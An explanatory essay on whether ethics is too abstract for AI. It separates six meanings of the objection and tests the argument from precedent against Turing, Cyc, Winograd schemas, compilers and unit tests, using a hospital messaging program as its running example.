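# Is Ethics Too Abstract to Implement in AI? What Earlier Computing Concepts Suggest

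## What "too abstract" can mean when said of ethics

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make a computer system's own decisions follow moral standards. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 magazine article, and researchers in the field first met at a symposium in 2005. A common objection is that ethics is too abstract to implement, because computers need exact instructions and moral talk consists largely of words like "fairness" and "respect". Nallur, Lloyd and Pearson (2021), in *Automation*, replied that several parts of computing once looked just as abstract, among them software engineering, mathematics and conversation in natural language, and that computers now do them well. Engineers automated the simplest possible step first and built on it, so perhaps they can do the same for ethics.

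This inference is the argument from precedent. Whether it works depends first on what the objection is, and people who call ethics too abstract mean at least six different things.

### Ethics inside the machine

Implementing ethics in a machine means making moral considerations affect what it does. A decision-making program takes in a description of a situation and selects one of the actions available to it. For example, a hospital might use a program to answer patients' messages. A patient writes at eleven at night to ask whether her scan shows cancer. The program has the radiologist's report, and it can send her the result, tell her that a doctor will call in the morning, or wait until then to reply. An ordinary program selects by whatever criterion its makers gave it, perhaps speed. The goal of machine ethics is a program whose selection also depends on what the hospital owes her. *Computational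 Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues, similarly describes the field as integrating moral philosophy into the decision-making process of an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions.

Other moral questions about the same program are easy to confuse with this one. The developer may have sold patients' messages to an insurer, or the hospital may use the program to replace nurses whom the patients would rather talk to. Both would be wrong even if every reply the program sent were faultless. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates these questions by treating machine ethics as concerned with machines as subjects, as opposed to the human use of machines as objects. The distinction matters here because a principle may be too abstract for the program but usable by the developers and hospital managers. They can ask a colleague what a general principle means and use their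 judgement, whereas the program has only what its makers put into it and what it extracts from data.

Engineers have two broad ways of getting moral considerations into the selection, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. They can program a rule that if the report mentions cancer, the system does not send the result and asks a doctor to ring. Or they can train the system on thousands of past messages, paired with replies that experienced nurses approved. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its replies come close to the approved ones. Nobody writes a rule about cancer, and possibly nobody can say exactly what the system has learned. Most of the behaviour of today's language models comes from training.

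Neither method settles what the rule should say or which examples count as good, so designers turn to moral theory, which has three main families. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so for them the right reply is the one that leaves the people affected best off. Deontologists judge it by duties and rights, which can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. A deontologist may hold that lying to the patient is wrong however much it would comfort her. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes a consequentialist robot as feasible but says it is much harder to see how anyone would build a deontological or a virtuous one. The claim about deontology is a little surprising, since a flat prohibition looks like the easiest thing to program.

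### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor describes four kinds of ethical agent, from the least to the most demanding. He first published the scheme in 2006, and writers on the subject still use it. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robots that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children as jockeys. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that checks the balance and hands over the right sum, and a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations,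 determine what to do, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit agents because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit agents too modest. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes differ only in degree.

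*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that a consistent notion of machine ethics exists, because weak versions stretch "having an ethics" to cover things that would not normally qualify and strong versions may describe nothing that currently exists. This objection is fair against the two ends of Moor's scale but weaker against the middle. Moor called explicit agents futuristic in 2009, but by 2026 researchers were scoring language models on moral reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how they do so, lists benchmarks such as MoralLens and PhilosophyBench, which test whether a model's reasoning matches consequentialist or deontological rationales. Whatever these models lack, they do process ethical information about a wide variety of situations, at least in text.

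How plausible the complaint sounds depends on the kind of agent someone has in mind. Few people would say ethics is too abstract for a cash machine, because the moral questions were easy and its designers already answered them, so the machine only has to check a number.

### Six complaints in one phrase

Suppose the hospital gives its message program a single instruction, to treat patients with respect. The simplest complaint is that this instruction is underspecified, meaning that someone must add detail before it determines what to do in a given case. It doesn't settle whether the program should use first names or release a scan result at eleven at night. It also doesn't rank respect against other principles, such as preventing harm, when they conflict. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, calls the result a conundrum over which principle takes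 precedence.

The remedy is to add detail until every case the system will meet has an instruction that somebody can defend. Defending the instructions is harder than writing them. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that nobody can deduce working requirements from a principle alone, because the requirements also depend on the technology, the setting and local norms, and each step from principle to requirement takes a new moral decision with its own justification. Everyone at the hospital may endorse respect, for example, without endorsing a rule against sending results after eight in the evening.

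A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no fact settles, which is different from lacking detail. Suppose the hospital adds that respect includes answering messages promptly. A reply after one minute is prompt and a reply after three weeks is not, but no fact determines exactly when a reply stops being prompt. The designers therefore cannot be expected to find the true boundary. They can instead set a limit of four hours, much as the law sets an age of majority. They can also make the system respond by degrees or have it pass doubtful cases to a person. Any of these deals with the vagueness as long as people can accept what happens in the doubtful cases.

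Moor (1979) pointed out in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that vagueness changes how one judges a machine. A record of hits and misses is enough when the standard is clear, as in picking winning horses. With fuzzy standards there is no such clear record, and the machine's justifications matter more. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used over 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. Although experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, they found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 75% of the time in a preliminary evaluation.

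Calling respect contested is a stronger claim, because it means that informed people disagree about the right reading of it, even though each side's reading may be definite. Medicine has held at least two readings. As Mittelstadt recounts, the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to maximise benefit to patients and minimise harm, and the profession has since moved towards respecting their autonomy. Under the older reading, the program might withhold a grim result for the patient's own good, while under the newer one it would tell her if she wanted to know. Adding detail to both readings only sharpens the disagreement. The two sides could settle it by agreeing on one reading, by using a procedure that the losing side accepts as fair, or by letting each patient choose. Engineers can help implement such a settlement, but they cannot provide it themselves.

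Even if doctors, nurses and patients all agreed, case by case, on which replies are respectful, there might be no finite set of rules that captures their judgments. The hospital writes the rule "always tell the patient the diagnosis" and then meets a patient who has asked not to know. It adds an exception, then meets another patient who would rather not know but whose infection endangers his wife. The complaint that ethics is not codifiable is that the list of exceptions never ends, and philosophers have also argued for this view. Some people who build AI systems agree. *ArGen* (2025) presents a method for turning moral principles, some of them from the Dharmic traditions of India, into machine-readable rules, but concedes that philosophical wisdom "cannot be fully captured in algorithmic form". It offers its rules as one interpretation among others.

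That wording goes further than the complaint requires. A trained neural network is also an algorithm, but the numbers inside it are not stated rules that anyone could read as a moral code. One could therefore answer the complaint either by producing the complete set of rules or by producing a system that handles new cases well without one. Moor took the second approach. He argued that people act ethically without an algorithm that tells them exactly what to do in every situation, and that a robot could have an equivalent of whatever procedure they use instead. The lack of a rule book is therefore no special obstacle for machines, though Moor's argument gives no method for finding the equivalent procedure.

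A set of rules can also be complete and exact but impossible or impractical for a computer to carry out. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it correctly in every instance. It is intractable if a program could solve it in principle, but the time or memory required grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger. Respect might become intractable if the hospital read it as a duty to find the course of care that would turn out best by each patient's own standards, by comparing every sequence of decisions open to the staff. Ten options a day for thirty days make 10<sup>30</sup> sequences.

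Overcoming this complaint seldom requires a complete search. Moor gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and became good enough to beat a champion. The hospital could likewise settle for good answers in reasonable time if it can tolerate an occasional bad one. Some problems are strictly uncomputable, but Moor noted that this limit seems to apply to humans as well.

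The remaining complaint is more about the machine than the instruction. Perhaps respect is an attitude. A nurse who says the right words while despising the patient does not respect her, and a program without feeling, understanding or conscience may not respect her either. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, held that the intelligence of a computer must be "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns". He granted that computers might reach correct decisions in some cases, but on bases that no human being should accept. Monett (2026), in *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, raises a related worry about people who credit unintelligent machines with ethical behaviour.

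One could answer by showing that the machine has the missing faculty or that the job does not need it. Moor argued that the job does not need it. He wrote that Weizenbaum confuses lack of information with lack of competence, since a physician from outside a community may make better medical decisions than anyone in it. In later papers he added that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and that a robot without empathy could work from a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them. This is persuasive if the hospital wants its patients treated respectfully, but it does not address the concern of someone who wanted the attitude itself, because it replaces the full ethical agent with the explicit one.

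### Who makes the complaint, and in which sense

Published complaints that ethics is too abstract are mostly about lists of principles and the people who are supposed to use them. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed such documents and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them.

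Mittelstadt takes this to be agreement only on words. He argues that commitments to fairness or human dignity are not specific enough to guide action, and that the terms are "essentially contested concepts", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's name for ideas with several conflicting readings that people can hold rationally and sincerely. So he makes two of the six complaints, that ethics is underspecified and that it is contested, and uses "vague" loosely for the two together. He does not think ethics is uncomputable. When he writes that people should expect and welcome "intractable" disagreements, he means persistent disagreements, not problems that take too long to compute.

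Much of his case rests on differences between medicine and AI development rather than on abstraction. Medical ethics relies on four principles that are just as general as those proposed for AI. He thinks they have had real influence because doctors share the aim of the patient's health, inherit centuries of professional norms, can draw on committees and precedents that turn principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers have little of this. Abstract principles can evidently guide people, but applying them takes a great deal of institutional work.

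Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Only the first is a complaint about abstraction. By "isolated" he means that the industry and the degree courses that train its workers largely ignore ethics, and by "toothless" that nobody is penalised for breaching the principles. Some of his evidence might count equally against very exact principles. He cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software developers and students to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group.

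Munn uses "meaningless" in more than one sense. The Montreal principle that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures is underspecified, because it doesn't cover what to do when a technology helps humans but damages the environment of other animals. "Sustainability" is contested, because advocates of free trade, the oil and gas industry and their critics can all endorse it while having different policies in mind. Munn also says that turning AI ethics into working practice promises to be "difficult or even impossible", because fairness has meant different things at different times, any technical version of privacy adopts one understanding of it, and designs involve trade-offs. These reasons support "difficult". They support "impossible" only if an implementation has to satisfy all the rival readings at once, and in that case the obstacle is the conflict between the readings.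 He offers no argument for the stronger claims about rules or computation. One of his own alternatives addresses underspecification by breaking ethics down into "measurable metrics and discrete goals", for instance through audits or face datasets balanced by gender and skin type.

Taddeo and colleagues report the "too abstract" charge against the AI principles of NATO and of the British, American and Australian defence establishments. Downes (2026) comes closest to separating the charge into its parts. He gives three reasons for not basing AI ethics on shared principles: they are too vague to apply, they lack unanimous support, and organisations that endorse them will drop them in particular circumstances. Dron and George (2026) replied that they disagree with him mainly about how he understands the word "principle".

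The most direct recent reply to Munn, Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), depends on the same word. Ratti separates principles from rules. A rule cuts off further reasoning, whereas a principle must be weighed against others. On this view, principles work like a constitution, which gives a general orientation and leaves communities to formulate standards for particular cases. Ratti traces the approach to the Belmont Report of 1978, an American statement on research with human subjects, whose three principles all parties could accept while disagreeing about how to apply them. People who complain that nobody can simply follow a principle are treating it as a rule. Ratti therefore thinks Munn is unfair to the part of AI ethics that uses principles to assess systems from outside and to orient the people who make them. But he adds that Munn's criticisms would be correct if someone proposed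 building such principles into the structure of a system.

Ratti defends abstract principles but concedes that a community must do the hard work of applying them. For machine ethics, the concession matters more than the defence, because a program has no community to consult while it is answering a message. Either people have turned the principle into standards beforehand, or the program has to weigh the considerations itself. Ratti's argument does not rule out a machine that can do this, and Moor's explicit agent is by definition such a machine.

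### The complaints are independent

Each of the six complaints can be answered in a way that leaves at least one of the others unanswered. The table gives such an answer for each complaint, using the instruction to treat patients with respect as the example.

| What someone supplies | Complaint it answers | A complaint it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A manual with an instruction for every situation the program meets | Underspecified | Contested: half the patients reject the manual's view of when to disclose bad news |
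| A four-hour limit on replies | Vague | Underspecified: the limit does not say what a reply should contain |
| Unanimous support for the autonomy reading | Contested | Vague: how much must a patient understand before her choice is her own? |
| A trained system that handles new cases well without stated rules | Not codifiable | Missing faculties: the system may have no regard for anyone |
| A fast method that finds nearly the best course of care | Intractable | Contested: people disagree about what makes a course of care best |
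| A machine with feeling, understanding and a conscience | Missing faculties | Underspecified: it still needs to know the hospital's policy on late results |

Complaints that are independent in this sense can still affect one another. The four-hour limit replaces a vague word, but people can then disagree about the limit. A training set can spare the designers the search for rules, but somebody has to decide which nurses' replies to put in it, and people can dispute that choice too. *Position* reports a similar gap in the testing of language models, where researchers have no shared dataset that links moral theories to general principles or detailed rules. Each benchmark therefore has its own set of norms, and nobody can compare the results against a common standard.

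A precedent from another subject can show at most that the complaints that applied there can be answered. If programmers overcame a lack of detail in software engineering, that is some reason to hope they can do the same in ethics, but it has no bearing on whether informed people will agree about respect. Giving a machine every human faculty would still leave the other five complaints unanswered. A good nurse has feeling, understanding and a conscience, but she still has to look up the hospital's rule on late results, and she may think the rule is wrong.

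## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

Most of the four-page paper by Nallur and colleagues is history. On software engineering, it begins with the view that writing good code is an art, then describes how programs that test small pieces of code made careful testing routine. On mathematics, it begins with the belief that no computer could have the flash of insight behind a proof, then lists proofs that computers found or helped to check, including a 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture. On conversation, it goes from ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords, to GPT-3, the leading language model when the paper appeared.

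The paper draws a method from this history. Engineers choose the smallest piece of work that has clear conditions for starting and finishing, automate it, and build on the result. In ethics, the first milestone might be a program that checks whether developers have removed bias from a dataset. Later, a bot might search a company's digital records for signs of unethical practice and write reports for a person to evaluate. Better tools might eventually infer the company's values from those records, much as a customer infers a product's quality from an ISO 9000 certificate, which covers the process that made it.

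These proposals mostly concern the people who build and deploy AI. The paper distinguishes their ethics from ethics inside the machine, which it describes as seemingly more abstract and not adequately addressed by current efforts. Its suggested first steps therefore address the area where the "too abstract" objection is weakest. A hospital could use such a tool to audit the data behind its message program, but the program would still need a way to decide whether to send a scan result at eleven at night.

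The paper raises three reservations about automating ethics. Automation could create new ethical problems, such as a lack of transparency or human control. People who rely on it may stop thinking and give up their own responsibility to act ethically. And the tools might have to be more intrusive than people would accept. These are reasons to hesitate before automating ethics, but they don't show that it is impossible. The paper's only claim about possibility is that there is "no known physical/informational limit" that makes the ethical evaluation of actions impossible.

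### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The paper does not set out its argument formally, but it seems to be this:

1. People once thought software engineering, mathematical proof and conversation too abstract for computers.
2. Computers now do these things as well as people, or better.
3. Engineers achieved this by automating the smallest workable step and building on it.
4. Ethics resembles the three precedents in whatever respects made that method work.
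5. No known physical or informational limit excludes the ethical evaluation of actions.
6. Therefore, engineers will be able to automate ethics in the same way.

The paper never states premise 4, but the argument needs it, because premises 1 to 3 are only about other subjects.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support a weaker conclusion, that the fact that a subject seems abstract does not prove that computers cannot handle it. One precedent would be enough, since a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. The strong conclusion, line 6, needs every premise. Nallur and colleagues lean towards it cautiously, writing that they "wonder" whether ethical AI might come about similarly and "speculate" about the first milestone.

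The weak conclusion is a good answer to someone whose only objection is that ethics feels too abstract for a machine, but it does not answer Mittelstadt, who gave specific reasons why principles are underspecified and contested.

### Turing on what machines will never do

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) discusses several such objections, which grant that machines can do various things but claim that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and telling right from wrong. He remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any slightly different one. Turing thought many of these limitations came from the very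 small storage capacity of most machines.

This explains why people believe the objection and so removes a reason for believing it, but it does not show that the objection is false. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He answered several items on his list individually, such as making mistakes and being the subject of one's own thought, but not telling right from wrong.

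Turing's reply therefore supports the weak conclusion but counts against the strong one. He warned that human works and customs are poor material for induction unless we examine a great many of them. Otherwise we may reason like English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Someone who infers from three successes that ethics will be next is also generalising from human works, and is relying on far fewer cases than the critics, who had seen thousands of machines.

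### Who thought the precedents impossible?

Premise 1 is a historical claim, but Nallur and colleagues name nobody who thought the precedents were impossible. They report that software engineers in the 1980s and 1990s thought testing was a good idea but did little of it, and that teams were reluctant to pay for code review because it took so much time and expertise. This shows that the work was expensive, not that it was too abstract for a computer. They do say that until about thirty years ago many mathematicians would have denied that computers could have "eureka" moments. But they cite none of them, and by their own account other researchers were already improving automated proof methods in 1965.

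People who doubted that machines could converse are easier to find, because Turing recorded their objections. His list of things people said a machine would never do included "use words properly". He also quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson's objection was that machines lack thoughts and feelings, so a program that writes good sonnets does not refute him.

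Premise 2 was only partly true in 2021, even on the paper's own evidence. Automatic code checkers, for example, still left the hardest parts of finding bugs to human reviewers. It is much easier to defend the premise now. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) treat it as common knowledge that language models are highly proficient at coding and complex mathematics.

Premise 3 fits testing better than it fits conversation. OpenAI did not build GPT-3 by adding to ELIZA's keyword rules. By the paper's own account, the field moved from symbolic methods to statistical and neural ones, which looks more like starting again than building on a small first step.

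### Counting the failures, and looking for limits

All three precedents are successes because the authors set out to describe how automation entered fields that people had considered too abstract. Suppose that in 1960 people thought thirty subjects too abstract for computers, and that computers have since mastered three. Someone could still cite the same three successes, but the success rate would be one in ten. This selection doesn't undermine the weak conclusion, because a counterexample is valid however it was found. The strong conclusion is a prediction, so judging it requires knowing about the subjects that computers have not mastered.

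How much premise 5 supports the argument depends on how likely researchers were to have found a limit if one existed, and the paper describes no search for one. Let *p* be the probability that researchers would know of a limit by now if it existed. Learning that they know of none multiplies the odds that there is no limit by 1/(1 − *p*). This would raise a 50% probability of no limit to about 91% after a thorough search (*p* = 0.9), but only to about 53% after a casual one (*p* = 0.1).

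Turing similarly wrote that he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say of the laws governing human behaviour, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." To illustrate this, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. His point counts equally against declaring ethics impossible because nobody has yet found the right procedure and against being confident that no obstacle exists because nobody has yet found one.

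Designers also face obstacles other than physical and informational limits. For example, patients disagree about when to disclose bad news, and designers have to deal with that disagreement.

### Cyc

Common sense is a useful test case because it is missing from the paper's list and because one team tried for decades to automate it in small steps. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd began Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand what everybody knows but nobody bothers to say. Lenat's examples in *CYC* (1995) include that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible to others but their heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

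The team wrote each assertion in formal logic so that a program could combine it with others. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example of working out whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. Cyc needs six rules of thumb, among them that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time. It concludes that people love their daughters, then that this person loves this daughter, and after about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption. The result is a strong argument but not a proof, because each rule is true only by default and has exceptions.

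Lenat thought that people had to do this work by hand because a program needs common sense to understand what it reads, and so cannot get common sense by reading. He expected that about a million hand-written axioms would be enough for the system to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s. In their midterm report on CYC, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might finish within five years. By 1995 the team had its million axioms, after a person-century of work. According to Lenat and Marcus, by 2023 the project had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of axioms, and people still checked each one by hand. Turing had estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, might write a program that could pass for human in conversation. He wanted a quicker method and proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

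It was also hard to make the pieces work together. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle combine any assertion with any other, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc instead used more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem.

Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But the project failed in its larger ambition, and Liu's 2025 obituary for it, *Cyc*, found no evidence of general intelligence after forty years and 200 million dollars. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes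 Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, and suggests that its philosophy may have failed to spread partly because the system was closed and proprietary.

In 1984 someone could have made the argument from precedent for Cyc, because no known limit excluded it and each small step was manageable. A fair record of the step-by-step method includes Cyc as well as unit tests.

### What happened to common-sense tests

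Lenat illustrated the need for Cyc with two sentences, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." Readers know at once that "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such questions, but that anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators can answer them easily.

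In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such pairs and based on a similar example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Changing a word or two reverses the answer, so a program that guesses gets 50%, while people should get nearly everything right. At a contest in 2016 no program did much better than chance. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on practice problems of the same kind.

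Lenat was thus wrong about what statistical methods could do with pronouns. The creators of the challenge were also wrong about what success would mean, since they had used pronouns as a proxy for common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build the test, concluded that it was natural and easy to mark but did not adequately measure common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding.

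Later results support him for the models of the time. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the sentences of WinoGrande, a larger successor test, and ran older open models on both versions. All the models did worse on the reworded version, with the largest Llama 2 model, for example, falling from 78% to 70%. Memorisation of test questions explained little of the models' scores.

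More recent models still make odd mistakes. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts how, in early 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk. Wu and colleagues then wrote 1,145 tasks with a similar hidden trap, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added distracting numbers. The best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the items that made a model fail. The models often had the relevant knowledge when asked without the distractions, and better prompts alone closed much of the gap.

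Models have caught up with ordinary people on a broader test, SimpleBench, which has over 200 questions on physical and social common sense, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6%, according to the website Tabbit.

A 2016 list of subjects that had defeated computers would have included common sense, but much of it would have been crossed off ten years later. This is good evidence for the weak conclusion. It is worse evidence for the claim that ethics will yield "in the same way", because the small hand-made steps fell short and most of the progress came from a method that Lenat had dismissed as a free lunch.

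### What a precedent must share with ethics

Premise 4 is that ethics is like the precedents in the respects that matter. The history of common sense suggests that one such respect is whether the same complaint applied to both. Nobody managed to write down complete rules for common sense, yet trained systems acquired much of it. This is a precedent for the complaint that ethics is not codifiable, but not for the complaint that ethics is contested, because Levesque's test required every sentence to have one natural reading. Kocijan and colleagues note that the schemas do not cover ethical issues such as whether to sacrifice one life to save many.

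Hardly anyone disputes Cyc's assertion that horses have heads, but Lenat and Marcus wrote that there will "never be universal agreement" on the core principles an AI should follow. To allow for this, they proposed many contexts, each with its own revisions to more general principles. The hospital's program could then represent both views about disclosing bad news, but somebody would still have to decide which one applies to the patient.

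A step-by-step method also requires the parts to remain correct when engineers combine them. A function that passes its tests can still fail inside a larger program, but engineers can test the larger program too. In ethics, a rule about honesty and a rule about kindness may each work well alone but give opposite instructions about the same scan result. If each new combination needs its own moral judgement, automating the parts saves less work than it seems to.

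Finally, people need a test of whether the machine has succeeded, and the test has to measure something close to what they care about. The Winograd schemas had clear right answers but still misled their creators about common sense. Nallur and colleagues build this requirement into their method when they describe automation as breaking a task into "simpler objectively evaluated parts". A reply to a patient may have some parts like this, such as whether it states the diagnosis correctly. But of three experienced nurses reading the same reply, one could call it kind, another evasive and the third negligent, and engineers could not use their verdicts as a test until someone had decided which nurse was right.

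## Breaking skilled work into small steps: compilers, tests and code review

Some people in the 1950s did think programming too abstract for a computer, though Nallur and colleagues name none of them. Computers then ran only numeric instructions, called machine code, and programmers wrote most programs in machine code or something close to it. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, John Backus recalled in 1976 that many of these programmers saw themselves as a "priesthood" whose skills were too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed simple aids for clerical work, but thought it a "foolish and arrogant dream" that a mechanical process could do the inventive work needed to write an efficient program.

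Backus had led the IBM team that created the programming language Fortran, so he was describing people who had scorned his own project. He also warned readers not to trust participants' memories, including his. For years he had said that the idea of using algebra in Fortran came from a demonstration at MIT. Then he saw a copy of the letter he had written to request the demonstration, and it showed that work on Fortran had already begun. He had better evidence about the priesthood, because a 1954 paper had reported that many professional users strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers.

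The program demonstrated at MIT was a compiler, which translates what a programmer writes into machine code. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had it translating algebraic formulas by January 1954, but it attracted almost no attention. An MIT paper that year covered it in fewer than 3 of its 28 pages, and a newsletter that reported extensively on the same computer never mentioned it between October 1954 and January 1956. Backus blamed the priesthood. Another plausible reason is that the programs it produced ran about ten times slower than hand-written code, when computer time was very expensive.

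Grace Hopper had met similar disbelief a few years earlier, while working on the UNIVAC computer. Hopper (1978) recalls in *Keynote Address* that "the Establishment" kept telling her a computer could not write a program because it could only do arithmetic and lacked human imagination and dexterity. She replied that the human dexterity went into the program that wrote the other programs, and that she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define". In May 1952 she took 200 copies of a paper on her first compiler to a conference and came home with about 100 of them.

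In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980), Hopper explained that programmers reused one another's routines but made mistakes when they copied them out and adjusted the addresses. She watched how she put a program together and made the computer do it the same way.

Hopper later built a small compiler that took commands in English, and showed her managers that it could take them in French and German too. Her team had only substituted one set of words for another. But the managers thought it obvious that a computer built in Philadelphia could not understand French or German, and the team spent four months assuring them that the compiler would use only English. Hopper said she had never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. The managers had judged the task by what a person would need in order to do it.

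### The Fortran team's narrower question

The sceptics had some evidence. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the automatic systems of the early 1950s slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten, which helped convince programmers that efficient programming could not be automated. Some promoters added to the scepticism by claiming that their systems had almost human understanding.

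The Fortran team asked whether a machine could translate a rich enough mathematical language into efficient enough code, at a low enough cost to be worth doing. They set aside the question of whether a machine could be inventive. Anyone could test the translation by timing the compiled program against a hand-written one. The team believed that few people would adopt Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

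The team divided the compiler into sections, each built by one to three people who agreed with those building the neighbouring sections on what theirs would receive and pass on. The IBM 704 had only three index registers, small fast stores that a program uses to keep its place in a table of numbers, and sharing them out well was hard. The team therefore had the early sections write code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, and later sections reduce the number to three. Nobody had planned those later sections at the start, so the team found part of the right division into steps only by doing the work. The project took more than two years, though they had expected to finish in about six months.

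Fortran came out in April 1957. The compiler sometimes astonished its builders by rearranging calculations in ways they would not have thought of as programmers. By the autumn of 1958, it was producing more than half the machine instructions for about 66 computers.

### What a compiler does with one formula

Suppose a programmer writes *w* = (*x* + *y*) × *t*. A simple compiler handles it roughly as follows:

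1. It splits the line into units: *w*, the equals sign, the opening bracket, *x*, the plus sign and so on.
2. It works out the structure from the rules of the language. In Fortran, a variable is an expression, an expression in brackets is an expression, and so are two expressions joined by an arithmetic sign. So *x* + *y* is an expression, and (*x* + *y*) × *t* is a larger one that contains it. The brackets mean that the addition comes first.
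3. It breaks the structure into single operations and gives the intermediate result a name, *z*. In the notation of Hopper's second compiler, which programmers had to write themselves, the result is:

```
ADD 00X 00Y 00Z
MUL 00Z 00T 00W
```

4. It looks for savings. If *x* + *y* also occurs elsewhere in the program, for example, the compiler can arrange to calculate it only once.
5. It replaces each name with a place in the computer's memory and each operation with the machine's numeric code for it.

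If *x* is 2, *y* is 3 and *t* is 4, the program should store 5 in *z* and 20 in *w*. Each step has a definite input and output, and people can check the final result by hand.

None of the steps depends on what *w* is for. If the programmer should have subtracted *y*, the compiler will produce an efficient program for the wrong formula. In 1954 the Fortran team predicted that their system would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a prediction Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. Programmers no longer had to choose machine instructions, but they still had to choose the formula and check whether it was right.

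### Tests and code review

Unit tests automate part of that checking. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer a programmer specified. In the 1990s Kent Beck wrote tools that made it easy to add such tests while writing the program. Nallur and colleagues note that one safety standard now requires tests of every function and every possible branch.

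Suppose the hospital's message program has a function that takes the time a message arrived and the time the reply went out, and returns "late" if more than four hours passed. A programmer might write three tests:

| Message arrived | Reply sent | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 12:00 | Not late |
| 09:00 | 13:00 | Not late |
| 23:00 | 04:00 the next day | Late |

A careless version of the function might just subtract the hours. It would pass the first two tests, but in the third it would calculate 4 − 23 = −19, which is not more than four, and return "not late". The test would fail, and the programmer would know that the function goes wrong around midnight. The computer can rerun all three tests whenever somebody changes the code.

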